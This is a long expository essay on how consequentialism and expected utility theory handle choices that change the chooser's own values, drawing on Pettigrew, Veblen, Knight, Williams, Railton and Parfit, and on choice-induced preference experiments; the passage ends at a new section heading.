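# Consequentialist decision-making when actions change the agent's own goals

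## What does it mean to treat a decision-maker as fixed?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on the value of its consequences compared with those of the alternatives. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that measures this value by the well-being of everyone affected. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and much of philosophy, similarly holds that an agent should pick the option it expects to turn out best. Each theory needs a standard of evaluation, which ranks outcomes as better or worse.

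Expected utility theory evaluates acts by the agent's own goals, which can change, sometimes as a result of the act itself. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) describes friends who became parents and then valued time with their child above time with their friends, though they liked their friends no less. A person deciding whether to have a child can foresee such a change, and then has two sets of goals by which to judge the decision, which may favor opposite choices. Critics often say that utilitarianism and decision theory treat the decision-maker as fixed, which can mean several things.

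### Two moral theories and a theory of choice

Classic utilitarianism, the doctrine of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, holds that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone, than any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits this doctrine into eleven claims, most of them independent of one another, including that only pleasure is good and that a benefit to one person counts as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Later consequentialists dropped some of these claims, but all must hold that rightness depends only on consequences. That requirement allows almost any standard for evaluating consequences. On the broadest definition, even the absurd theory that acts are right when they increase the number of goats in Texas is consequentialist.

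The choice of standard for judging outcomes matters a good deal when an agent's goals can change. A hedonist ranks outcomes by pleasure and pain, and G. E. Moore also gave weight to beauty and knowledge. Neither ranking depends on the agent's goals. If a hedonistic utilitarian stops caring about strangers, their pain still counts against her acts. Preference utilitarians hold that an outcome is good to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences, so an act that changes preferences also changes the standard for judging outcomes.

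Expected utility theory is meant for people who must decide rationally without knowing what their decision will lead to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. It is not a moral theory. The philosopher Johanna Thoma reports that it is commonly read as requiring people to take the appropriate means to their ends, whatever those ends are. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* likewise describes a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate, so a miser and a philanthropist can both follow it perfectly.

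The moral theories and the theory of choice can still use the same calculation. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. If actual consequences determine what is right, Alice acted wrongly, though nobody would blame her. A utilitarian can instead say that Alice acted rightly, given the consequences she had reason to expect. Those consequences can be calculated as a decision theorist would calculate them, but using everyone's well-being instead of Alice's own goals. Most utilitarians, however, do not want people to calculate before every act. They offer their principle as a criterion of what makes acts right, much as the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball whether or not the golfer works out the forces.

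The word "utility" often causes confusion here. Earlier economists used it to mean a quantity of pleasure, and thought that a person prefers one thing to another because it yields more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how later theorists reversed this explanation. Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences. A modern utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent values it, and the outcomes need not involve anybody's pleasure.

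### The expected utility formula

The value of an act *a* is

V(a) = Σ P(s given a) × U(a and s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, exactly one of which is true. P(s given a) is the agent's degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that *s* is true, supposing it does *a*. U(a and s) is how much the agent values having done *a* in that state. V(a), the act's expected utility, is the probability-weighted average of its possible utilities. A rational agent chooses an act with the highest V.

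Pettigrew illustrates this with a learner driver who must decide whether to practise for a test four weeks away. In a version with invented numbers, she gives herself an 80 per cent chance of passing if she practises and a 40 per cent chance if she does not. Practice is a chore, so she assigns passing a utility of 10 without practice and 8 with it, and failing a utility of 2 without practice and 1 with it.

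V(practise) = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6

V(don't practise) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

The learner should practise. If she doubled every utility and added 1, the totals would become 14.2 and 11.4, but the advice would stay the same, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two cities is hotter. Only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful, so it makes no sense to say that she values one outcome four times as much as another. There is also no automatic way to compare her 8 with somebody else's 8, or with her own 8 in ten years.

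### Derived and fundamental preferences

The learner's preference for practising could disappear in two different ways. First, she might hear that the local examiner passes nearly everyone. If her chance of passing without practice rises to 90 per cent, V(don't practise) becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, which is higher than the value of practising even if practice made a pass certain. Her utilities have not changed. Her preference for practising was a derived one that depended on her belief about how to get a licence, so it disappeared when that belief changed.

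Alternatively, she might come to loathe practising, so that passing with practice drops to 5 and failing with it to 0. V(practise) falls to 4.0, below 5.2, though she believes exactly what she believed before about her chances. What has altered is a fundamental preference, one that does not rest on beliefs about how to get something else. (Philosophers also speak of extrinsic and intrinsic preferences, which is nearly the same distinction.)

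New information can cause either kind of change, so knowing that someone has learned something does not show which kind occurred. Pettigrew notes that a serious diagnosis can lead a person to change their values. The new values may not follow from the diagnosis and the person's old goals, since the news may simply have changed what the person cares about.

Decision theory handles derived changes well, because new information updates the probabilities in the formula. A fundamental change gives the agent a different U, and the formula has no rule for getting from one U to the next. It is also hard to dismiss either U as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in the tradition of David Hume, reason can criticise a preference only when it is inconsistent with the agent's other preferences or derives from them through a false belief. If a person has two consistent sets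 of fundamental preferences at different points in life, a Humean therefore has no grounds for calling either set wrong. Some philosophers reject this view and argue that preferences are a kind of belief, open to correction like any other.

### Three senses of "fixed"

Treating a decision-maker's goals as fixed could mean assuming that they stay constant over time, that nothing the decision-maker does affects them, or that the decision-maker formed them independently of other people. These assumptions are separate, and it is easy to find cases that violate one but not another.

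Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, has a pension scheme that will donate a tenth of his payments to effective charities if he makes a binding commitment now. He would like to commit, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. His goals change over time, but his decision about the pension does not change them. Cheragh is wondering whether to write the novel she has planned for five years, and knows that writing it would raise her literary standards. In her case, the agent's own act changes her goals, and it could do so without anyone else's involvement. A woman who took her religion from her parents and never wavered from it has constant goals that her later acts do not change, but other people formed those goals.

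The two ideas people most easily confuse are constancy and independence from one's own acts. Constancy concerns only the life a person actually leads, whereas independence also concerns the lives she could have led. If Cheragh never writes the book, her standards may stay the same until she dies. They would then be constant, but they would still depend on her choice, because writing the book would have changed them.

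A critic therefore has to say which assumption is wrong and give evidence that bears on it. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) observes that values can change gradually or abruptly, under outside pressure, from within, or with no specific catalyst. A survey in which people's values drifted with age would refute the assumption that values stay constant, but it wouldn't show whether anyone's choices had caused the drift.

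### Aneri's choice

All three assumptions fail in Pettigrew's example of Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one as a conservation officer for the local council. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job mostly means following protocols from committees she will not sit on, but it leaves her some freedom to make her own decisions. Police work leaves very little, and she would find it frustrating with her present values. But Aneri knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs and the company they keep, and she expects police training to make her value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

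The following utilities are illustrative and fit that description.

| Aneri's values | Conservation work | Police work |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 6 | 3 |
| After joining the police | 4 | 7 |
| After conservation work | 6 | 3 |

Aneri currently prefers conservation to police work, by 6 to 3. If she takes the conservation job, her preferences will stay the same. If she joins the police, she will come to prefer police work, by 7 to 4. She will be glad of whichever choice she makes, so asking which one she will be glad of can't help her decide. Cheragh, by contrast, will regret her choice whether or not she writes her novel. If she doesn't write it, she will regret its absence, because it would have met her present standards. If she does, she will acquire higher standards that the novel doesn't meet.

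Aneri's case is hard because the expected utility formula doesn't determine which values she should use, although it can account for her uncertainty about the future. Suppose she thinks police training is 80 per cent likely to change her. If she judges police work by the values she will have when she is doing it, its expected utility is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, just above conservation at 6. If she judges it by her present values, police work scores 3 however likely the change is.

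One argument for letting Aneri's present values decide is that she is choosing now. Pettigrew partly agrees, since someone who would gladly swap her values whenever new ones were likely to be better satisfied hardly holds them. But he also thinks it is a kind of parochialism never to let future values count, because that leaves a person stuck with the values she happens to have. A compromise between Aneri's present and future selves would need a weight for each and a common scale on which the later Aneri's 7 really is more than the present Aneri's 6.

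### What the numbers measure

How serious Aneri's problem is depends partly on what a utility is. Realists think a utility measures a state of mind, namely how strongly Aneri values something. On this view, her preferences between options follow from her beliefs and utilities by way of the formula. Constructivists start with her preferences instead. If these are coherent enough (she does not, for instance, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), a representation theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities and utilities reproduces them. These numbers summarise her preferences and need not correspond to any separate quantity in her head.

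The dispute continues. Elliott (2026), in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, makes the same distinction for probabilities and defends a form of realism in which probabilities represent a real psychological quantity that helps to cause preferences. Pettigrew is also a realist about utilities, because he wants a theory that people could use to deliberate. He argues that when we make up our minds, we consider what the world is like and what we value, and form our preferences from these.

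Many economists have gone further than constructivism about the numbers requires. They have treated preferences themselves as patterns of choice, with no claim about anyone's mind. One difficulty is that people seem to have preferences between things they can never choose between, such as the different prizes they might win in a lottery.

A constructivist may think Aneri's puzzle is confused. Her present preferences between the two careers already take everything into account, including how much she cares about what her later self will value, and her utilities are whatever utilities reproduce those preferences. Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing this objection, and concedes that it would succeed if constructivism were true. But it succeeds only if Aneri has already made up her mind. In the story she has not, and a summary of preferences she has yet to form cannot help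 her form them. She still has to decide what to prefer, and constructivist decision theory requires only that the resulting preferences be coherent.

A realist can state the problem inside the theory. Pettigrew separates an agent's local utilities, which record what she values at a given time, from the decision-making utilities she should use in the formula when she chooses. The table lists Aneri's local utilities. On the realist reading, these are facts about her at different times, and she still has to work out which decision-making utilities they support.

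## Does consequentialism assume an agent outside time and society?

Critics have complained for more than a century that theories of choice leave out the agent's history. Some were criticizing economics and others utilitarianism, which affects what their arguments can prove. An economist who describes people inaccurately has made a scientific mistake, but a moral theory is about what people ought to do, so it may still be right even if people are nothing like the economist's description.

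### Veblen and Knight on economic man

The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *Why is Economics Not an Evolutionary Science* (1898), blamed the failures of economics on a faulty conception of human nature. Economists had pictured a person as a "lightning calculator of pleasures and pains", a "globule of desire" that outside forces push about but never change. In this picture, a person's desires are not explained by his past or affected by what he does.

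Veblen thought that the psychology and anthropology of the day had made this picture outdated. On the newer view, a person's desires come from heredity and past experience, built up under particular traditions and material circumstances. As people adapt means to ends, the ends change cumulatively too. The same happens to communities, where a tool adopted for one purpose alters people's habits of thought and so alters their later purposes. Veblen therefore rejected all three kinds of fixity, holding that people's goals change over time, that their own activity helps to change them, and that other people's traditions help to form them.

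Veblen also conceded that while a person is acting, the desires that guide the action are final as far as that person is concerned. Only a scientist observing from outside sees them as the product of a history. Decision theorists can accept this, since their formula needs only the goals a person has when choosing. Veblen declined to ask what end economic development ought to reach, because he thought the question lay outside science. His argument gives economists a good reason to study where desires come from, but it doesn't settle which of two conflicting sets of desires a person should follow.

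Frank Knight, another American economist, argued in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922) that wants are not just unstable but naturally grow, and that people know this about themselves. He thought an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". A chess player acts as if nothing in life mattered more than capturing the opponent's pieces, yet he knows this is not his final end. Knight thought most conduct was like this. People treat an aim as final for the time being, and achieving it mainly gives them a basis for further striving.

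His evidence came from everyday observation and literature. He observed that people spend money on things that make them less comfortable, and that someone with nothing to worry about will soon fall in love or set off for the North Pole. This is persuasive evidence that people want more than comfort, but weaker evidence that they want better wants, since a polar explorer may simply want to reach the Pole.

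Knight also found a difficulty for any critic of fixed goals. Criticising an end requires a standard, but the standard looks like another end, so the person is only comparing two ends, which is a job for economics. Knight concluded that real criticism of values must resemble literary criticism, with no rule beyond using good judgement. He quoted a colleague's formula that the test of goodness is that good people choose it on reflection, and the test of good people is that they choose the good. He admitted that this was intellectually unsatisfactory.

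He was more convincing about what follows if satisfaction is the only good. No want is then higher than any other, and the best wants to have are small ones that are easy to satisfy. On this view, Cheragh, the would-be novelist, would be foolish to write her book, because writing it would raise her literary standards. Someone who thinks she might have a good reason to raise her standards must believe that something besides satisfaction makes one set of wants better than another.

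### What economists assume about preferences

Later economists dropped the hedonism but still largely assumed that preferences are stable. According to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, neoclassical economics assumes that people have stable preferences that do not depend on context, and judges outcomes by how well they satisfy those preferences. Behavioural experiments have undermined this assumption. A common response, which Infante and colleagues criticise, is to treat the choices that conflict with it as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without them. That response is little use for a transformative choice, one whose outcome changes the chooser's values, because the change is not a mistake that an economist could correct for. New parents, for example, may come to prefer time with their child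 to time with their friends.

Assuming that goals are stable is harmless for many purposes. A person buying a car needs a stable ranking only while choosing between a few models. Knight had made the general point that a factor can be constant over a short period and variable over a long one. Choosing a career may also take only a few weeks, during which the person's goals hardly change, but the results last for decades. Although her goals are stable while she chooses, she still has to decide whether to judge those decades by them.

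The expected utility formula does not assume that an agent's utilities are stable. Hausman (2006), in *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory*, begins with a gamble that pays $100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise. Its utility is U($100)/2 + U($0)/2. Students new to the theory tend to think this calculation explains why an agent prefers the gamble, though a constructivist would disagree. Either way, the calculation starts from her utilities for money and does not show where they came from or whether they will be the same next year.

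*Consequentialism in dynamic games* defines consequentialism in decision theory as evaluating an act solely by the consequences it may bring about. A change in the person acting is one of those consequences, so the theory can count it, but it has no rule for choosing between her old utility function and her new one.

### Williams on commitments

Bernard Williams's objection concerns how a utilitarian has to regard her own life. It appears in the second half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), a debate in which J. J. C. Smart defends act-utilitarianism, the view that the rightness of each act depends on its own consequences. Williams starts from an old observation that happiness comes from caring about things other than happiness. People have what he calls commitments to a person, a cause, an institution, a career or even the pursuit of danger. A sensible utilitarian will welcome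 these commitments, because people who have them may well be happier.

A committed person who decides as a utilitarian must treat her commitment as one possible source of satisfaction among all those she can affect. She must also weigh everyone else's projects, including harmful ones she could frustrate, so what she ought to do depends to an unlimited extent on what other people are doing. In one of Williams's cases, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job researching it and knows that a more zealous chemist will take the job if he refuses. In another, Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Utilitarianism may require George to give up the conviction around which he has built his life, just because of how other people have arranged things. Williams says that this makes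 him a "channel" between everybody's projects and the best outcome, and so attacks his integrity.

Williams anticipated the utilitarian reply that George's misery at giving up his convictions should count as a harm in the calculation. He argued that a person who can treat a deep conviction as an amount of discomfort to weigh against other quantities has already given it up. Łukomska (2022), in *Moralność wyalienowana*, considers this the central point. On her reading, Williams objected chiefly to how utilitarians understand the relation between a person's identity and her actions, so refining the theory's recommendations does not answer him.

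Williams's objection does not require an agent whose goals never change. He notes that a commitment can be central to only one period of a person's life, and that taking something seriously is different from persisting with it. He thinks the utilitarian is wrong about George, who should refuse the job, but probably right about Jim. In both cases, he rejects the idea that finding the answer is only a matter of adding up satisfactions.

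In the doctoral thesis *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, Venkatesh uses ideas from the socialist tradition to defend utilitarianism against Williams. He points out that any project depends on countless other people, with whom its owner interacts through the global economy. George could not have become a chemist without teachers, suppliers of glassware and people to grow his food. If projects are already social, it is less strange that other people's needs should bear on whether to continue them. This is a fair correction to the picture of a private self threatened by everyone else's interests, but it does not settle whether George could regard his conviction as dispensable and still hold it.

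### Too rigid or too fluid?

The philosopher Adrian Piper makes almost the opposite complaint to Veblen's. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, she argues that a utility maximiser's commitments are all conditional. He may value knowledge or friendship, but only as long as this maximises utility, so he "fluidly adapts" his values to his circumstances. In the extreme case, he may not have enough psychological consistency to feel like the same person from one moment to the next.

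Piper discusses a reply from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who says that a utilitarian who thinks it extremely unlikely that he will ever have to give up his central values can be as wholehearted in his commitment to them as he is confident that he won't have to. Piper doubts that this is very wholehearted, and she has a point. Frankfurt's reply concerns how likely circumstances are to call for a sacrifice, but the complaint is about what the utilitarian would do if they did. For example, a husband who is certain that he will never meet anyone better may still be willing to leave his wife if he did.

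The two complaints can both be true of one agent, though they sound incompatible, because an agent's highest aim can stay fixed while its other aims change. Veblen's calculator wants happiness, and nothing that happens to him changes this. If he is also clever, he will take up or drop friendships, careers and causes whenever doing so would make him happier.

Piper goes further and argues that maximising utility is no standard at all, because the notion of utility is either empty or inconsistent. This seems too strong as an objection to hedonism. Pleasure may be hard to measure, but someone who aims at it is aiming at something in particular. The objection also fails against decision theory, because an agent's utilities already include how much she values friendship, so maximising utility is not a further goal that competes with it. If she judges a proposed change of goals by her current goals,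 she has no reason to adopt a new one merely because it would be easy to satisfy.

### Character as a consequence

If Veblen's portrait were part of utilitarianism, utilitarians would have to ignore how acts affect the people who perform them. John Stuart Mill thought Jeremy Bentham had come close to doing this, and so had misused the principle of utility. In an 1833 essay, Mill complained that Bentham had confused the principle with a count of each act's "specific consequences". Mill wrote that an act also tends to strengthen the state of mind that produced it, and that this state of mind will lead to other acts.

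Suppose a shopkeeper can tell a lie that nobody will discover and whose specific consequences do 5 units of good on balance. The lie also raises by 10 percentage points the chance that she will become a habitual liar, which would do 80 units of harm. With this effect on her character included, the lie scores 5 − 0.1 × 80 = −3, so she should tell the truth. This calculation uses only ordinary act-utilitarianism. Williams agrees that an act-utilitarian must take an interest in anything that affects the amount of satisfaction in the world, including rules, institutions and dispositions of character.

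Mill also held that people's ends change. In *Utilitarianism* he says that people first want money for what it will buy and then come to want it for itself, and that virtue can become part of a person's happiness in the same way. He didn't think people are formed in isolation either. Venkatesh uses as an epigraph a passage in which Mill bases the strength of utilitarian morality on the desire for unity with other people, which he expected to grow as civilisation advanced. Since consequentialism's most famous defender held these views, the theory does not need an agent outside time and society.

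### A changing agent and a changing standard

What consequentialism does need is a standard for ranking outcomes, and different standards treat Aneri's choice between conservation and police work differently. Suppose she would get 50 units of pleasure from a career in conservation and 60 from police work, because training would leave her content with rules that she now finds irritating. A hedonist looking only at Aneri's own pleasure ranks police work higher. He would give the same ranking before her training and after it. The change in Aneri matters to him, since it is why police work scores as high as 60, but it does not change what he is measuring. (A utilitarian would add the pleasures and pains of everyone else her work affects.)

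An objective list theorist holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. If self-direction is prominent on the list, conservation may rank above police work, and it will still do so even if Aneri later thinks self-direction overrated. The ranking itself depends on what she does only if her own goals are the standard. In that case, conservation ranks higher by her present values, but police work ranks higher by the values she would have as an officer.

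Smart gives a rough algebraic picture of the rival standards. Let *x* be the pleasantness of an experience, and *y* and *z* its other good qualities. For Bentham, only pleasure counts, so a children's game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. For Mill, who distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones, value behaves like *x* × *y* × *z*. For G. E. Moore, who thought knowledge good even without pleasure, it behaves more like (*x* + 1) × *y* × *z*. A joyless piece of study with *x* = 0, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3 is worth nothing on Mill's formula and 6 on Moore's. If the student's tastes change and the work becomes a little enjoyable, *x* rises to 1 and the values become 6 and 12, but both formulas stay the same.

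Keeping the agent's attitudes out of the formula isn't always easy. Mill's test for a higher pleasure was that people acquainted with both kinds would prefer it, but acquaintance may have changed their tastes. Smart found it difficult to assess the case of a man who gets endless pleasure from electrodes in his brain. People dislike the prospect of such a life, although they would presumably enjoy it once they were wired up. Smart suggests that "happy" partly expresses approval, so onlookers can decline to call the man happy. But a standard that includes what people approve of will change when their approval changes. Williams replies that a strict utilitarian has no source for this extra approval and ought to call the initial dislike irrational or mistaken.

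A strict hedonist can accept this, though many people will see it as a good reason to reject hedonism. The hedonist's standard doesn't change because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, including Aneri's present and future opinions. The same is true of objective lists.

Some preference utilitarians try to steady their standard by counting only the preferences people would have if they reasoned well and knew the relevant facts. As Łukomska reports, Williams objected that such preferences might have nothing in common with anyone's actual ones. People who never came to want what they supposedly should want would be dissatisfied with the results. Nor would it necessarily help Aneri, who could know everything about both jobs and still value conformity more in one life than in the other. (When an act changes what many other people want, a preference utilitarian has the same problem on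 a larger scale.)

A standard can also stay the same while the agent stops accepting it. Smart believed that ultimate moral principles express people's attitudes, and he based utilitarianism on the sentiment of general benevolence. He allowed that there may be no ethical system that appeals to everyone, "or even to the same person in different moods". If Aneri were a utilitarian, police training would not change the utilitarian ranking of her options, but might make her less inclined to consult it. This possibility matters when utilitarians themselves recommend that people stop thinking like utilitarians.

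### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

The best-known consequentialist reply to Williams uses this possibility. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a husband, John, who is very attentive to his wife. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help one another where they are well placed to, and that he knows his wife's needs better than anyone else. His wife might reasonably be hurt by this explanation. John seems alienated from his affections, as Williams would expect of a utilitarian.

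Railton replies by naming the two uses of a moral principle. Under subjective consequentialism, people should decide by working out which act would do the most good. Objective consequentialism is only a criterion of rightness, under which the right act is the available one that in fact does the most good. A person can accept the objective doctrine and reject the subjective one. For example, if calculating spoils marriages, an objective consequentialist has a reason to calculate less.

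This may look like pretence, as though John had only learned to keep his reasons to himself. Railton answers with cases in which people do better at something by ceasing to aim at it. A coach tells a tennis player obsessed with winning that he must care more about the game and less about his results. The player takes the advice and comes to love playing. This love is genuine even though he acquired it in order to win, and he does not think about winning while he plays. But if he found that his love of the game was making him lose, he might try to change his attitude again.

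Railton calls someone who takes this approach to morality a sophisticated consequentialist. Such a person has a standing commitment to a life that is right by the objective standard, but does not especially care about thinking like a consequentialist. She forms real attachments and acts on them directly. She is a consequentialist because she would try to live differently if she came to believe that her way of life was not morally defensible.

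She will sometimes do the wrong thing by her own standard, and may know it. Railton's Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda, makes an extra trip to see her when she is feeling low. The fare would have done more good as a donation towards a well in a drought-stricken village, so by the objective standard Juan should have donated it. But a man able to do that while his wife was feeling low might have to be a much colder man, who would do less good over his whole life. Railton applies the standard separately to Juan's acts and his character, and concludes that Juan may have the character he ought to have even though it leads him to do some things he ought not to do.

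Smart had wanted something similar, since he recommended spontaneity but insisted that each act be judged by its results. Williams thought Smart could not have both. He held that the only point of a doctrine about which acts are right is to guide people when they decide, so act-utilitarianism has to be a doctrine about what to think when deciding. Railton's distinction avoids this objection because people can also use a criterion of rightness outside the immediate decision, for instance to choose which habits to cultivate or to review how their lives are going.

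Another possible reply would make the change of character unnecessary. *The Alienation Objection*, a discussion on a website devoted to utilitarianism, calls it the subsumption strategy. On this view, a utilitarian can care directly about particular people, because utilitarian benevolence includes concern for each of them. John could want his wife to be happy for her own sake, not for the sake of the general good. This deals well with the coldness of his explanation, but it does less for Juan, who cares about Linda more than he cares about the villagers and does not want to stop.

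### Theories that tell people not to believe them

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) asked whether results like these count against consequentialism. He called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people who try to achieve the aims it gives them will, on the whole, achieve those aims less well. Consequentialism may be indirectly self-defeating for people in general. If everyone were a pure do-gooder, always trying to produce the best outcome, the world would lose much of the happiness that comes from loving particular people and wanting to do particular things well. Parfit replied that, in that case, consequentialism implies that it would be wrong for people to make themselves pure do-gooders or to remain so. He used the term "blameless wrongdoing" for acting wrongly from a motive that it would be wrong to lose.

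Juan has changed his motives while keeping his beliefs about what is right. But people might be able to keep the best motives only by believing some other moral theory, such as one on which parents have a basic duty to favour their own children. By consequentialist standards, people should then make themselves believe that theory instead. Parfit called a theory with this property self-effacing. He thought consequentialism was unlikely to be wholly self-effacing, since it would probably be better if some people went on believing it.

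Parfit denied that a theory is false just because it is self-effacing. He imagined a universe ruled by Satan, who makes belief in the best theory have bad effects by that theory's own standards. Satan would not thereby change which theory is best. The example is convincing as far as it goes, because the truth of a claim is usually separate from the usefulness of believing it. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) disputes Parfit's conclusion that a theory need not be flawed if it is only indirectly self-defeating. Williams had already said that if utilitarianism determines nothing about how people think, and requires only that they think in whatever way is for the best, it is no longer worth calling utilitarianism. Much of this dispute is about whether a moral theory has to be something people can live by or need only be a correct account of what is right. Parfit's example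 will not persuade anyone who thinks a moral theory should also guide people.

Williams also argued that if moral blame is only a tool for improving behaviour, it works best when the people blamed don't know this, because they respond to blame that they think is fair. A society in which a few utilitarians understood blame this way and everyone else held ordinary beliefs about it would depend on concealment. The same difficulty arises within one person, because someone who regards her own guilt as a tool for improving her conduct will find it hard to feel sincerely guilty.

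The argument about pure do-gooders does not settle which motives a particular person should cultivate. The outcome might be worse if everyone were a pure do-gooder, but one more of them in a society of ordinary parents and friends might do a great deal of good. Which motives a person should cultivate depends on her own case, given what other people are like, and some people may do best to go on calculating.

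### Can the sophisticated consequentialist change back?

Railton's counterfactual condition describes what Juan, as he is now, would do if he thought his way of life indefensible. After ten years of marriage, or of any other way of life, the condition may no longer be true of him. To revise his dispositions when they start doing more harm than good, he has to notice the change and care about it. The dispositions themselves can make him less able to do either. For example, if he has learned not to think about the cost of visiting his wife, he may be slow to notice when it goes up.

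Losing the ability to revise a habit can have large consequences. Consider an official who trains herself to follow her department's rules without weighing each case. Suppose that under a decent government this habit does 10 units more good a year than case-by-case judgement would, but that each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a corrupt government takes over for good, after which obedience does 40 units of harm a year. Over 20 years she can expect about 12.2 years under decent rule and 7.8 under corrupt rule. If she can no longer question the habit, its expected value is 12.2 × 10 − 7.8 × 40 = −190. If she would notice the change and return to using her judgement after one bad year, there is a 64 per cent chance that she does 40 units of harm once, and the expected value is 122 − 0.64 × 40, about +96.

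These figures are also invented, but they show that whether a habit is worth acquiring can depend almost entirely on whether it can be undone. A consequentialist can take this into account when she decides whether to acquire the habit. But she has to estimate it correctly in advance, because if she is wrong and loses the ability to question the rules, she will not discover the mistake herself.

She could try to monitor herself, as Smart's utilitarian does when he treats rules as rules of thumb and looks for exceptions. Williams argued that this monitoring spoils some of the qualities it is meant to protect. He thought nobody can be truly spontaneous while reassuring himself that his spontaneity is for the best. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, extend the worry to Railton. They argue that even if consequentialism is only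 a background disposition and never a motive, it still governs the relationship, and the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Someone who would end a friendship as soon as it stopped being for the best is an odd sort of friend, even if the occasion never arises.

Ordinary friendships have limits too. Most people would end a friendship if they discovered that the friend was a murderer, and nobody thinks them alienated for that. The sophisticated consequentialist differs in that many more situations could in principle trigger a review. She can make reviews rarer by reserving them for serious and obvious harm, which brings her closer to an ordinary friend, but she will then go on doing smaller harms without looking into them.

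Some dispositions are valuable partly because they are hard to revise. Williams gives the example of a strict utilitarian in conflict with an aggressor. The utilitarian is committed to taking any pre-emptive step that would prevent the worst outcome. The aggressor knows this and raises the stakes, and each further step looks justified to the utilitarian although the series ends in disaster. Williams thought a firm disposition against pre-emption was more likely to limit such conflicts, even when it leads to a worse outcome in the particular case. If the disposition gave way whenever calculation seemed to require it, the escalation could start again. A consequentialist may therefore have good reason to become someone who will not recalculate, accepting the risk that circumstances will change.

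Neither Railton's distinction nor Parfit's defence guarantees that people will be able to revise what they have trained themselves to feel. How easily they can do so is a question for psychology, and the answer surely differs between a habit of obeying rules and love for a spouse. But the official need not rely entirely on her own vigilance. She can take the post for a fixed term, or ask a colleague who has not had the same training to tell her when the rules have begun to do harm.

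## Do people's own actions change what they want?

Aneri, who is choosing between two jobs, expects police training to make her value conformity more. Psychologists and economists have studied changes like this since the 1950s. The main difficulty is that people's choices also reveal what they already want. If police officers value conformity more than other people do, the job may have changed them, or they may have applied because they already valued it.

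Even when people's preferences really do change, their fundamental preferences may stay the same, since new information can also lead people to prefer something different. Most experiments record only ratings or behaviour, and either kind of change could produce the same ratings.

### Brehm's experiment and its flaw

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate a set of household appliances. Each woman then chose one of two appliances to keep and rated the whole set again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen appliances and fell for the rejected ones.

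The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort of having thoughts or actions that conflict. A woman who chooses the toaster over the lamp knows that the toaster has faults and the lamp has merits. She can ease her discomfort by coming to like the toaster more and the lamp less. Psychologists repeated the experiment for fifty years with art prints, holidays and other options, and usually got Brehm's result.

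But the method tends to produce this result even if nobody's preferences change, as Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. Their proof assumes only that ratings are an imperfect measure of what people like, and that people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose Ann slightly prefers the toaster to the lamp. A careful rating would be 6 for the toaster and 5 for the lamp, but she hurries and gives both a 5. She then chooses the toaster, and on the second round she rates more carefully and gives it a 6. Bill slightly prefers the lamp. He also gives both a 5 at first, chooses the lamp and later gives it a 6. Neither person's preferences have changed, but the experimenter compares chosen items with rejected ones, and for both Ann and Bill the chosen item has gone up by a point. The two corrections would cancel out if the experimenter compared toasters with lamps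 instead.

The same problem affected an experiment that Egan, Santos and Bloom published in 2007. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they seemed to like equally. A child who took A then chose between B and a third sticker, C, which she had seemed to like just as much. B was chosen by 37 per cent of these children, compared with 53 per cent of children who had been given A without choosing it. Rejecting B seemed to have made the children like it less.

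Chen and Risen disagreed. A child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B, and C is above B in two of these three orders. If the orders are equally common, about a third of the children should take B even if their preferences haven't changed, which is close to the 37 per cent who did.

To measure the size of the problem, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. Between the two rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places for students who chose first, and by 1.75 places for students who had not yet chosen. This difference could have been due to chance. In a second experiment, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places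 for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Better experiments on choice

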